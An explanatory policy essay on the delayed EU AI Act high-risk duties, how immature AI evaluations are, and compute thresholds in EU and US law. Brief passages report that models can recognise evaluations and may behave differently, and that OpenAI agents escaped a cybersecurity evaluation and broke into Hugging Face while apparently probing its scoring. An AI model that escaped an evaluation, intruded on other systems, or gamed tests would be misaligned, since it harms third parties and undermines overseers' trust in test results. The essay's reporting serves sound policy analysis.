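Writing standards for AI is also difficult. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists problems including random variation in how AI systems behave, their dependence on data and immature evaluation methods. An engineer can test a lift's cable with a known weight, but an AI system may give different answers to the same question, and good results for one group of people may not carry over to another. The committee also works by consensus, so a disagreement about how to handle these problems can hold up a whole draft.

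In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026, almost three and a half years after the Commission's original request. It covers quality management (how a provider organises its work), which is probably easier to standardise than a test for accuracy or bias. The others were still in development on 21 October, ten weeks before the target quarter ended.

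### Two ways to postpone the duties

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that would, among other things, delay the high-risk duties. Legislators kept the delay but changed how it would work.

| | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Law adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that support is ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
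| AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission proposed a threshold rule with a backstop. The support it had in mind was mainly standards, but other compliance tools could also count, so the Commission would have had some discretion over when to start the countdown. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out that the final dates would apply even if the support never arrived. According to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), the Council adopted the law on 29 June 2026. The adopted law has only the final dates, which makes it a deadline rule.

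The trigger in the Commission's proposal could only have brought the duties forward. For Annex III uses, it would have done so if the Commission had confirmed before 2 June 2027 that support was ready. If CEN and CENELEC had finished at the end of 2026 and the Commission had taken two months to review the standards, the duties would have started around the end of August 2027, about three months earlier than they now will. If the standards had slipped by another six months, the duties would have started on the same date with or without the trigger. Legislators gave up the chance of a somewhat earlier start, and firms got a date they could plan around.

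In the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators briefly explain that they postponed the duties because the standards were late, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to enforce them. They say they want legal certainty and no further delays, and they tell the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time. They do not discuss the trigger they had removed. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the final adoption, also mentions legal certainty and a fixed timeline.

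Legal certainty is a plausible reason. Under the trigger, a company selling hiring software might have had only six months' notice, which is short if it had to redesign the product. Slaughter and May thought the proposals and the slow process of passing them added to many businesses' uncertainty.

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), reports that industry was divided. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for the two fixed dates that later became law. SME United, which represents smaller firms, wanted to keep the link to standards because its members depend on them. Two telecommunications groups wanted a full year after the standards were in place. By 18 March 2026, both the Council and the Parliament's responsible committees supported fixed dates.

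A fixed date also gives companies a better reason to help finish the standards, which they take part in drafting. If the duties start only when the standards are ready, a company that dislikes the duties gains from slow progress. With a fixed date, it has to comply even if the standards are late, and complying without them is harder.

This works only if companies believe the date, and 2 August 2026 was also a fixed date. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* records that the amending law came into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. For months, firms had to either prepare for duties that would probably not start or gamble that legislators would act in time, and those that gambled did better. Congress had similar trouble keeping to a date for ending analog television.

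### What the EU did not postpone

The delay did not apply to most of the Act. Eight prohibitions, including a ban on social scoring, have applied since February 2025. A ninth took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Most transparency duties began on 2 August 2026 as planned, although providers of generative AI already on the market had until 2 December to start marking its output as AI-generated.

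The duties on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, also stayed in force. They have applied since August 2025, although these models have no harmonised standards either. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any. It points developers to a Code of Practice, but following the code does not give them the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

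The EU started one set of duties without standards and postponed another because the standards were missing. The number of firms involved probably explains much of the difference. Few companies build the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission supervises them centrally. High-risk systems come from a great many providers, some of them small, and national authorities supervise most of them. Without common standards, authorities in 27 countries could easily interpret the law differently, a risk legislators mention in the recitals.

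The Commission has started to use its powers over general-purpose models. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three organisations argue that the most demanding duties still rest on developers' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to check them. A regulator can evidently request safety information before it has a standard, but it may struggle to assess what it receives.

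### Was the postponement justified?

The main argument for the delay was cost. The European Commission warned in its proposal that missing standards and delays in designating authorities could make compliance much more expensive. It estimated that the later dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment, because it regarded the amendments as technical. Niestadt reports no estimate of the harm that the duties would have prevented during the delay, to compare with the savings.

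Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, considered the extension reasonable. The consumer organisation BEUC and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory were among those who objected. They had a stronger case than critics of the FCC's delay, because that delay did viewers little harm. Firms in Europe can use AI to screen job applicants or assess borrowers without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements until December 2027 at the earliest. Other laws still apply to these systems, but the Commission calls the existing protection insufficient in its overview.

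The duties might not have achieved much in August 2026, though, because governments were late in appointing the authorities to enforce them and the bodies to carry out outside assessments. Some careful firms would have complied anyway, but others would have had less to fear from ignoring the rules. These late appointments are a better reason for postponement than the missing standards, since the EU had already shown with general-purpose models that duties can start without standards.

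Neither reason applies equally well to every duty. Certain organisations will have to assess how an Annex III system would affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. They need a form for this more than a technical method, and the Commission published a draft template for comment in November 2026, but the duty does not apply until 2 December 2027. Legislators could have started such duties earlier and postponed only those that depend on measuring a system's performance.

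For some systems the delay will last much longer than sixteen months. With limited exceptions, a high-risk system that is on the market before the duties apply does not have to meet them until its provider significantly changes the design. Legislators confirmed in 2026 that this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit in time can keep selling identical ones without additional obligations. The delay gives providers sixteen more months to bring Annex III systems to market under the old terms. Many of these systems will probably lose the exemption when their providers update them, but the rule gives providers some reason to rush a product to market and then leave its design alone, even if a change would make it safer.

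In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the postponement from the opposite direction, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only bought more time. Standards may be finished and authorities may be working by the end of that time, which would help firms comply. But finding out whether the duties are too strict would take experience of applying them.

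### A committee instead of a contest

By 1993 the FCC's committee had test results for four rival digital systems. The process that the European Commission describes for AI standards has no rival drafts and no test laboratory. The JTC 21 committee agrees on a text, and officials approve it if they judge that it gives the protection the law requires. Their approval is weaker evidence than the FCC's test results, since a hiring system could follow an approved standard and still treat applicants unfairly. The EU may therefore learn less from extra drafting time than the FCC learned from extra testing time.

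The EU can correct a mistake more easily than the FCC could. If a cited standard turns out to be inadequate, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation. Firms would then have to change their procedures, whereas changing a television standard could have meant replacing millions of sets.

Competition also made the FCC's contest easier to scrutinise, since each developer had a motive to point out faults in the other designs. Outsiders may find it hard to learn who argued for what in a consensus committee. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, where they advise on the law but do not draft or vote. Yet when Corporate Europe Observatory asked in 2025 which organisations the committee's experts belonged to, the Commission said it had no documents showing this.

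The group complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that it reviewed the substance of their work before approving it. But because these standards will be key to how the law works, she encouraged the Commission to press the bodies to be more open, and made suggestions. She publicised the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

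Openness and speed may conflict here. CEN and CENELEC tried to save time by giving the most delayed drafts to a small group of people already involved, which makes it harder for newcomers to influence the drafts. Wider consultation could slow the work again, and the high-risk duties will now start in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished, unless legislators move the date again.

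## Should evaluation standards wait for better tests?

AI evaluations in 2026 are useful but immature. Researchers still disagree about basic methods, and even a good test can become outdated within about a year. These problems are a strong reason not to write a particular test into law, but a much weaker reason to delay requiring developers to test their models and disclose the results.

### How mature are evaluations?

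NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Its request for comments on the document closed in March 2026. In October the UK's AI Security Institute was still publishing guidance on gaps in the testing of the most advanced models, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026).

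People seem to find it easier to agree on how to run a test than on what the score means. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, published in July 2026, offers good practice for running evaluations but does not cover how to build one or how to interpret the results. It also leaves out attacks on a model's safeguards and tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, although it refers readers elsewhere for agent tests.

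Tests also become outdated quickly. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, about twice as high as two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

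The Remote Labor Index followed the usual advice on how hard a new test should be. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) cites Ofir Press, who created a well-known programming test. Press thinks the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% when a test comes out, and that a test on which they already score 80% is dead. The best score on the index started inside that range but rose about sixteenfold in 13 months. Scores can still rise further, but a legislator who had set a warning threshold of 10% in October 2025, hoping for several years' warning, would have had 13 months at most.

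A test can also measure the wrong thing. Many safety evaluations try to find out whether a model could help an unskilled person do something dangerous, such as make a biological weapon. Evaluators can test this cheaply by asking the model biology questions, which leading models answer well, or at greater expense by putting people in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, either with access to AI models from the middle of 2025 or with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group (roughly four people) completed the whole set, compared with almost 7% of the internet group (roughly five), a difference that was not statistically significant.

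The models may still have helped. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, and so few people finished the set that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. But the result suggests that a model's good answers to biology questions are a poor guide to what novices can do in the lab with its help. The result also applies only to models from mid-2025. Developers had released better ones by the time the result came out, and the models of December 2026 are far more capable.

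Small choices in the design of a test can also change the result. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities by more than 100 conference participants, notes that different evaluations of an AI system's values can produce very different results because of simple aspects of the experiment. El Filali and Bedar note that a model may do far worse if the tester leaves out the formatting it saw in training, and that even the spacing of the text can matter.

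Better statistics can fix some of this. In its report AI 800-3, NIST applied a more careful statistical model to the results of 22 leading AI models on three common tests. In many cases, it measured the uncertainty of the scores more precisely than current techniques. That helps with random error, but it can't make a biology quiz measure laboratory skill.

Another problem is that models can often tell a test from ordinary use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested models on a mixture of transcripts from tests and real conversations. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave with customers.

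### The case for waiting

A bad official test can give false assurance. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for more standards in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. But it also warns that passing a checklist could give "a false sense of rigor" about a study.

They illustrate how this could happen with an invented study of a medical model that flags possible heart attacks. The researchers claim to have found the parts of the model that do the reasoning. Auditors check the data, repeat the main experiments on fresh examples and get similar results. They notice only afterwards that the study measured success by the probability the model gave to "urgent", without comparing it with the probability of "not urgent". When they make that comparison, several of the supposedly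 important parts have no effect or the opposite effect. An auditor whose checklist did not include the choice of measure would have approved the study.

Another reason for caution is that developers may game the tests. Song and colleagues want evaluators to keep their materials secure and up to date to make this harder. Models may game tests too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. An official test would need protection from both the models taking it and the companies that build them.

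The remaining worry is that a legal standard would freeze methods that researchers are still improving. It is strongest for the least understood tests, such as those for agents.

### Is it too early to standardise?

Lan and colleagues answer this objection, and their own field shows what can happen without common methods. Two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory explanations of how a neural network performed the same task. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that nobody could compare them because their experimental methods differed.

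Lan and colleagues want researchers to start with open discussion and drafts that anyone can revise, rather than impose a finished framework. This is their reply to people who think it is too early for standards. They say the first attempts will be imperfect but will show where people disagree and leave a record of the arguments. If the field waits, it may grow too large and varied for anyone to organise.

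This is a good argument for starting to write standards, but not for making them compulsory. Lan and colleagues themselves say that nobody should adopt or trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

They also respond to the objection that the field changes too fast. They argue that general approaches last longer than particular techniques, just as good programming habits have outlasted many programming tools. This seems right for evaluation habits such as recording which version of a model was tested, but it is less convincing for the tests themselves, as the Remote Labor Index shows. Even in interpretability, one popular technique can find different features in the same model when researchers rerun it with a different random starting point.

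*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach for trials like the one Hong and colleagues ran. It contains 33 guidelines, such as keeping the same version of the model throughout a trial and checking whether the control group secretly uses AI. For a new claim about AI's effects, it recommends requiring a result that chance would produce less than once in 200 trials if the AI made no difference. The usual limit in science is once in 20. As the field matures, institutions could turn some of the guidelines into formal requirements, such as registering a trial's plan in advance.

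The model for this is a set of guidelines on openness in science. A committee proposed them in 2015, and others refined them for a decade as thousands of journals and organisations adopted them. A decade would be very slow for AI, but the 33 guidelines do need some trial period, because nobody has yet shown that following them improves research. The paper recommends expert review and pilot testing before governments rely on them.

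Some agreement would be useful now, starting with definitions. Evaluators often say they measure "uplift". The think tank RAND uses the word for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK institute uses it for the help AI gives people who want to cause harm. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one version of a model to the next. If a law required companies to report "uplift" without defining it, nobody could compare the numbers.

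Early use can also improve the tests. El Filali and Bedar say that delaying evaluation until an AI system is "ready" is one of the most common mistakes in building one, because even small, imperfect tests give useful feedback. They are mainly advising companies, which can drop a bad test the next day. A legislature can get the same benefit only if someone has the power to replace the test quickly.

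### Four things the law could fix

People who argue about whether to standardise evaluations now often have different rules in mind. A law could require developers to test their models, require them to disclose the method and results, specify the test they must use, or set a result that a model must achieve before release. In the two-period model, acting now is better when the early benefit exceeds the expected loss from committing too soon, so the answer differs between these rules.

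| What the law fixes | Early benefit | Cost of adopting a better method later | Act now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duty to test | Moderate, since careless developers have to look | Almost none | Yes |
| A duty to disclose method and results | High, since others can compare and criticise | A new form | Yes |
| A particular test | Small, or negative if it misleads | New rules, new software and a break in the record | Only if an agency can replace it quickly |
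| A pass mark | Uncertain | A new limit and probably a fight over it | Not as an automatic rule |

Under a bare *duty to test*, a developer can switch to a better method without any change in the law. But the developer can also choose an easy test, so most of the duty's value depends on disclosure.

A *duty to disclose* lets outsiders notice when a test is easy. The report would have to state which version of the AI system was tested, what instructions and tools it received, and how many attempts it had, since each of these can change the score. It would also have to state how uncertain the result is. A score means little without these details. Disclosure also makes better methods more likely, because researchers can see which tests failed to predict real problems. In the model, it therefore raises the chance of improvement after a rule is in force.

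The guidelines for randomized trials suggest how such a duty could grow. At the lowest level, researchers need only say whether they followed each good practice, and how. At the next level they share their data and code, and above that an independent party checks the work. At the top level, others repeat the analysis or run a new trial to see whether the result holds up. Legislators could require the lowest level at once and the independent check later, when there are enough qualified people to do it. They should not stop at the lowest level for long. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", and a developer's unchecked report still requires a good deal of faith.

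Full publication would sometimes be a mistake, however. Developers can train models on published questions, and the details of a weapons test could help people who want to build weapons. Developers could instead give the full record to the regulator and publish a summary.

Whether to require a *particular test* depends largely on where the requirement appears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has an early benefit of 5, a better test would be worth 50 more, and the better test has a 0.9 chance of appearing in the next period because tests become outdated so quickly.

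| Where the test appears | Early benefit | Cost of replacement | Fixing now minus waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a statute | 5 | 30 | 5 − 0.9 × 30 = −22 |
| In an agency's guidance | 5 | 4 | 5 − 0.9 × 4 = +1.4 |
| In an agency's guidance, but the test misleads | −5 | 4 | −5 − 0.9 × 4 = −8.6 |

Even in the best of these cases, the gain is small, and it disappears if the test gives false assurance. An agency might still require a common test for one well-understood danger, alongside any other tests the developer chooses. That would produce some comparable results without treating a pass on the common test as proof that a model is safe.

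A *pass mark* is the hardest to justify now, because it requires both a good test and some knowledge of how much danger a given score represents. For example, if regulators had based a limit on help with biology on written questions in 2025, they might have blocked models that made little measurable difference to novices in the laboratory. Had they used the trial by Hong and colleagues instead, they would have cleared those models on the evidence of about nine people who finished, and learned nothing about later models.

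But if the law contains no limit, a developer could release a model that does badly on every available test. A less drastic rule would require an outside review after a worrying score, instead of an automatic ban. A mistaken limit would then delay the developer, and the reviewers could consider evidence that the test had missed. Developers might still try to stay just under the limit, so the regulator would need the power to order a review on other grounds.

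### What the EU and the United States ask for

El Filali and Bedar find that regulators in both places treat evaluation as essential but deliberately leave its technical content open, because detailed rules would soon be obsolete. The EU goes further by making evaluation compulsory. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". There is no harmonised standard for these models, so developers have to work out for themselves what that phrase means.

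The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, asks companies that sign it to evaluate their most capable models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The companies should try to bring out the model's full abilities, give evaluators enough time and access, and report the methods and results to the Commission's AI Office. They should normally also use independent evaluators, unless they have looked for qualified ones and found none. The Code's drafters evidently doubted that there would always be enough qualified evaluators.

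The EU requires companies to test and disclose, but the Code does not name a compulsory test or a common pass mark. Each company must define its own levels of risk in advance and explain which it considers acceptable. This arrangement fits the two-period model well, but a company can choose a lenient limit, and the AI Office needs enough expertise to recognise one.

American guidance is voluntary. NIST's general framework for managing AI risk recommends that organisations document their test sets, measures and tools, but does not specify how much testing is enough. NIST's draft AI 800-2, which closed for comment in March, covers automated tests of language models and recommends that evaluators define their objectives before choosing tests to meet them. In a comment on the draft, researchers at Princeton urged NIST to treat reliability as an objective separate from accuracy. An average score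 can hide that a model succeeds at a task on one attempt and fails on the next, which matters a great deal if the model is running something important.

NIST has since moved on to trials with people. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduced a draft on 24 November, and NIST will take comments until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI (Croxton, 2026, *'Super Intelligence'*). The NIST center responsible for the draft, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

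The White House's own testing framework is also voluntary. On 3 August, the White House announced that the framework was final but did not release the document, the measures or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework concerns models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but they don't obviously apply to the whole framework. While it remains secret, outsiders can't improve the method and other developers can't adopt it.

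### Is there a contest for better tests?

The FCC's wait after 1990 was productive because a contest was under way. Anyone could enter, independent laboratories compared the entries, and the FCC had announced a date for its decision.

AI evaluation is open to new entrants in a sense, since anyone can publish a test and NIST invites comments on its drafts. But no agency has promised to choose among the tests, so someone who invents a better one gains attention and perhaps some customers, with no prospect of seeing it become the standard.

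NIST has begun to provide something like a neutral laboratory. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data hidden from outsiders, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Hiding the data makes it much harder for a model to do well by memorising the answers. The program will start with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

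However, this programme compares models, whereas the FCC's laboratories compared candidate standards. The equivalent for AI would be to run rival tests on the same models and see which gave the right answer, which is possible only if the laboratory already knows the answer. Lan and colleagues describe a small example from interpretability called InterpBench, a set of 86 partly artificial networks whose internal mechanisms researchers know in advance. Researchers can therefore check whether a method for finding such mechanisms is right about these networks. A secure laboratory could do the same for safety evaluations, using models with known abilities and hidden faults. A test that missed the faults would drop out, much as Narrow-MUSE did in 1993.

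Competitors would also have to trust the laboratory. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, and that two White House officials have been helping to manage it for six months. If that is right, a company that lost a contest there might suspect that politics had influenced the result. The FCC's main test centre depended on industry money, which carried its own risk of bias, but it was somewhat separate from the government.

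AI evaluation has no decision date. NIST sets deadlines for comments, but it is writing voluntary guidance and doesn't have to choose a binding test. "State of the art" in the AI Act has no date either, since its meaning changes as the methods change. This avoids locking in a bad test, but it also lets developers and researchers avoid settling which test is best for a given danger. A regulator could announce a date for choosing one and make the choice expire after a year or two.

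Private buyers may supply some of the missing pressure. In Gekker, Steratore and colleagues' *AI Security Priorities* (2026), more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh among the most important needs in AI security. They ranked specifications for top-level red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, second for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells these services.

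In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) want insurers to support accredited auditors and standards for AI agents, much as insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. Trout's own company works in AI insurance, but the incentive is real. An insurer loses money when a system passes a test and then causes damage, so it has a reason to pay for accurate tests, while the system's developer may not. This incentive is weakest for the worst cases. Trout and colleagues expect that cover for catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack would need special institutions and perhaps government support, so governments would probably also have to pay for many of the tests for those risks.

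## Should compute reporting wait for a better measure?

Developers can count the computation used in a training run much more reliably than anyone can test what the finished model can do. But the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling, so a fixed compute threshold becomes a less accurate indicator of danger over time. This is a serious problem for laws that use compute to decide which models to regulate, though it is a weak reason to delay requiring developers to report compute. The American state laws that use a compute threshold don't require developers to report how much they used.

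### How to count the operations

A language model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. To make a prediction, it does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. That makes six, so

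training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in American rules.

The formula needs adjusting for other designs and training methods. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the developer should count only those. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the training software rewards the good ones. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token instead of six.

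A developer can also calculate compute from the hardware. Suppose 12,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, run for 100 days. At full speed they would perform just over 10^26 operations. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and if these averaged 40% of full speed, they would perform about 4 × 10^25. The run would therefore be above the American threshold if the developer assumed full speed, but well below it if the developer used the actual speed. A reporting rule has to specify which method to use, but that could be done in a page of regulation.

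### What belongs in the total

Agreeing on which computation to count is harder. After the main training run, developers usually fine-tune a model on a smaller set of examples and apply reinforcement learning. California, New York and Illinois all count this later training. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that this later training could push a model over the compute threshold even if the original run stayed below it.

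The rule becomes awkward when a company fine-tunes somebody else's model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, gives the example of Airbnb, which extensively uses Qwen, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. California's law seems to require Airbnb to add the compute used to train Qwen to its own total. Airbnb might then count as a frontier developer because it had trained a customer-service assistant, and it could not easily check because Alibaba had not disclosed Qwen's training compute. But if the original training were left out, other companies could build very capable products on downloaded models and escape the law. Curl would count both but cover only companies with a substantial AI development business. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, by contrast, a company that modifies a model normally takes on the developer's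 duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can rival the teacher with far less training, so Curl thinks officials may need to count the teacher's compute toward the student's total. But a teacher can have dozens of students, and adding all of its training compute to each one would put even very small models over the threshold. New York's original law had a separate test for distilled models, which legislators removed in March 2026, before the law took effect. The same question arises with synthetic data, which one model produces for training another. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to produce synthetic data, while the state laws do not mention it.

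The largest omission is inference, the computation a model uses when people run it. A model can often do better by reasoning at length, or by making many attempts and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing thresholds and finds that none attaches any duty to inference. It suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in a model that reasons longer and makes repeated attempts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of performance for this reason.

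Adding inference compute to the total would be a mistake, though. A popular chatbot uses a lot of it because it has many users, which does not make any single answer more dangerous. The developer could separately report the amount it allows for one task, which would be more informative. But the developer cannot set that limit for a model that outsiders run on their own machines.

### What the thresholds trigger

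President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created the first working compute threshold, according to LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Companies had to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including training plans, security measures and safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Both numbers were provisional, because the order directed the Commerce Department to define its own technical conditions and keep them up to date. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, so the reporting requirement lasted less than fifteen months.

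The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can amend the threshold unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but not these duties.

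The California, New York and Illinois laws all define a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For their heavier duties, they add a revenue test of $500 million a year.

| Rule | Compute line | What crossing it triggers | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023–2025 | 10^26 | Reports on training plans, security and safety tests | Commerce Department |
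| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notice to the Commission, evaluations, risk reduction and incident reports | The Commission, subject to objection |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Basic facts about each model and incident reports; for large developers, a safety framework and risk summaries | The Legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much the same, plus registration of large developers | The Legislature |
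| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit of large developers from 2028 | The Legislature |

California's law has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists what a developer must publish about a new model, including its release date, languages and intended uses, but the list doesn't include training compute. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* doesn't list it either, although New York's new AI office can consider additional reporting requirements and could probably ask for it. The EU comes closest to a reporting duty, because developers must record their training compute in technical documents that the Commission's AI Office can request.

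In October 2025, only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations by outside estimates, and most of California's requirements applied only if the developer also met the revenue test (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The shared definition's reach has grown since then. Illinois's governor signed its law on 6 July 2026, and Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. New York's law and the first of Illinois's duties take effect in January 2027 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

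Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July, they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced models, which went to two House committees. The bill used the same 10^26 threshold but allowed officials to adjust it by rule (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026).

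*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals that existed by 4 December. One is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on the "inputs" to developing frontier models. Officials could hardly enforce a limit on compute without reports of how much each company uses. None of the three would override stronger state laws, and any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

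Even a crude public compute threshold lets a developer work out whether the rules apply. The scope of the White House's unpublished testing framework is less clear. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers.

### The efficiency objection

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same performance with less compute each year. A 2024 estimate for language models is that the compute required halves every eight months. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a slower rate of 16 months. If a capability needs 10^26 operations today and the requirement halves every h months, then after t months it needs

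10^26 × (1/2)^(t/h)

| Months from now | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 16 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 32 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 48 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

The compute needed for the same capability also falls below the EU's threshold, after about 27 months at the faster rate and 53 at the slower rate. New York's law will take effect 15 months after California passed its own. By then, at the faster rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations when California passed its law will need about 2.7 × 10^25, and neither state's law will cover a new developer that trains one.

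These rates are rough averages for AI performance in general, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability could fall much faster or more slowly. But even the slow rate would make a fixed threshold obsolete within a few years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that more efficient training could make definitions based on compute less relevant to regulators' goals.

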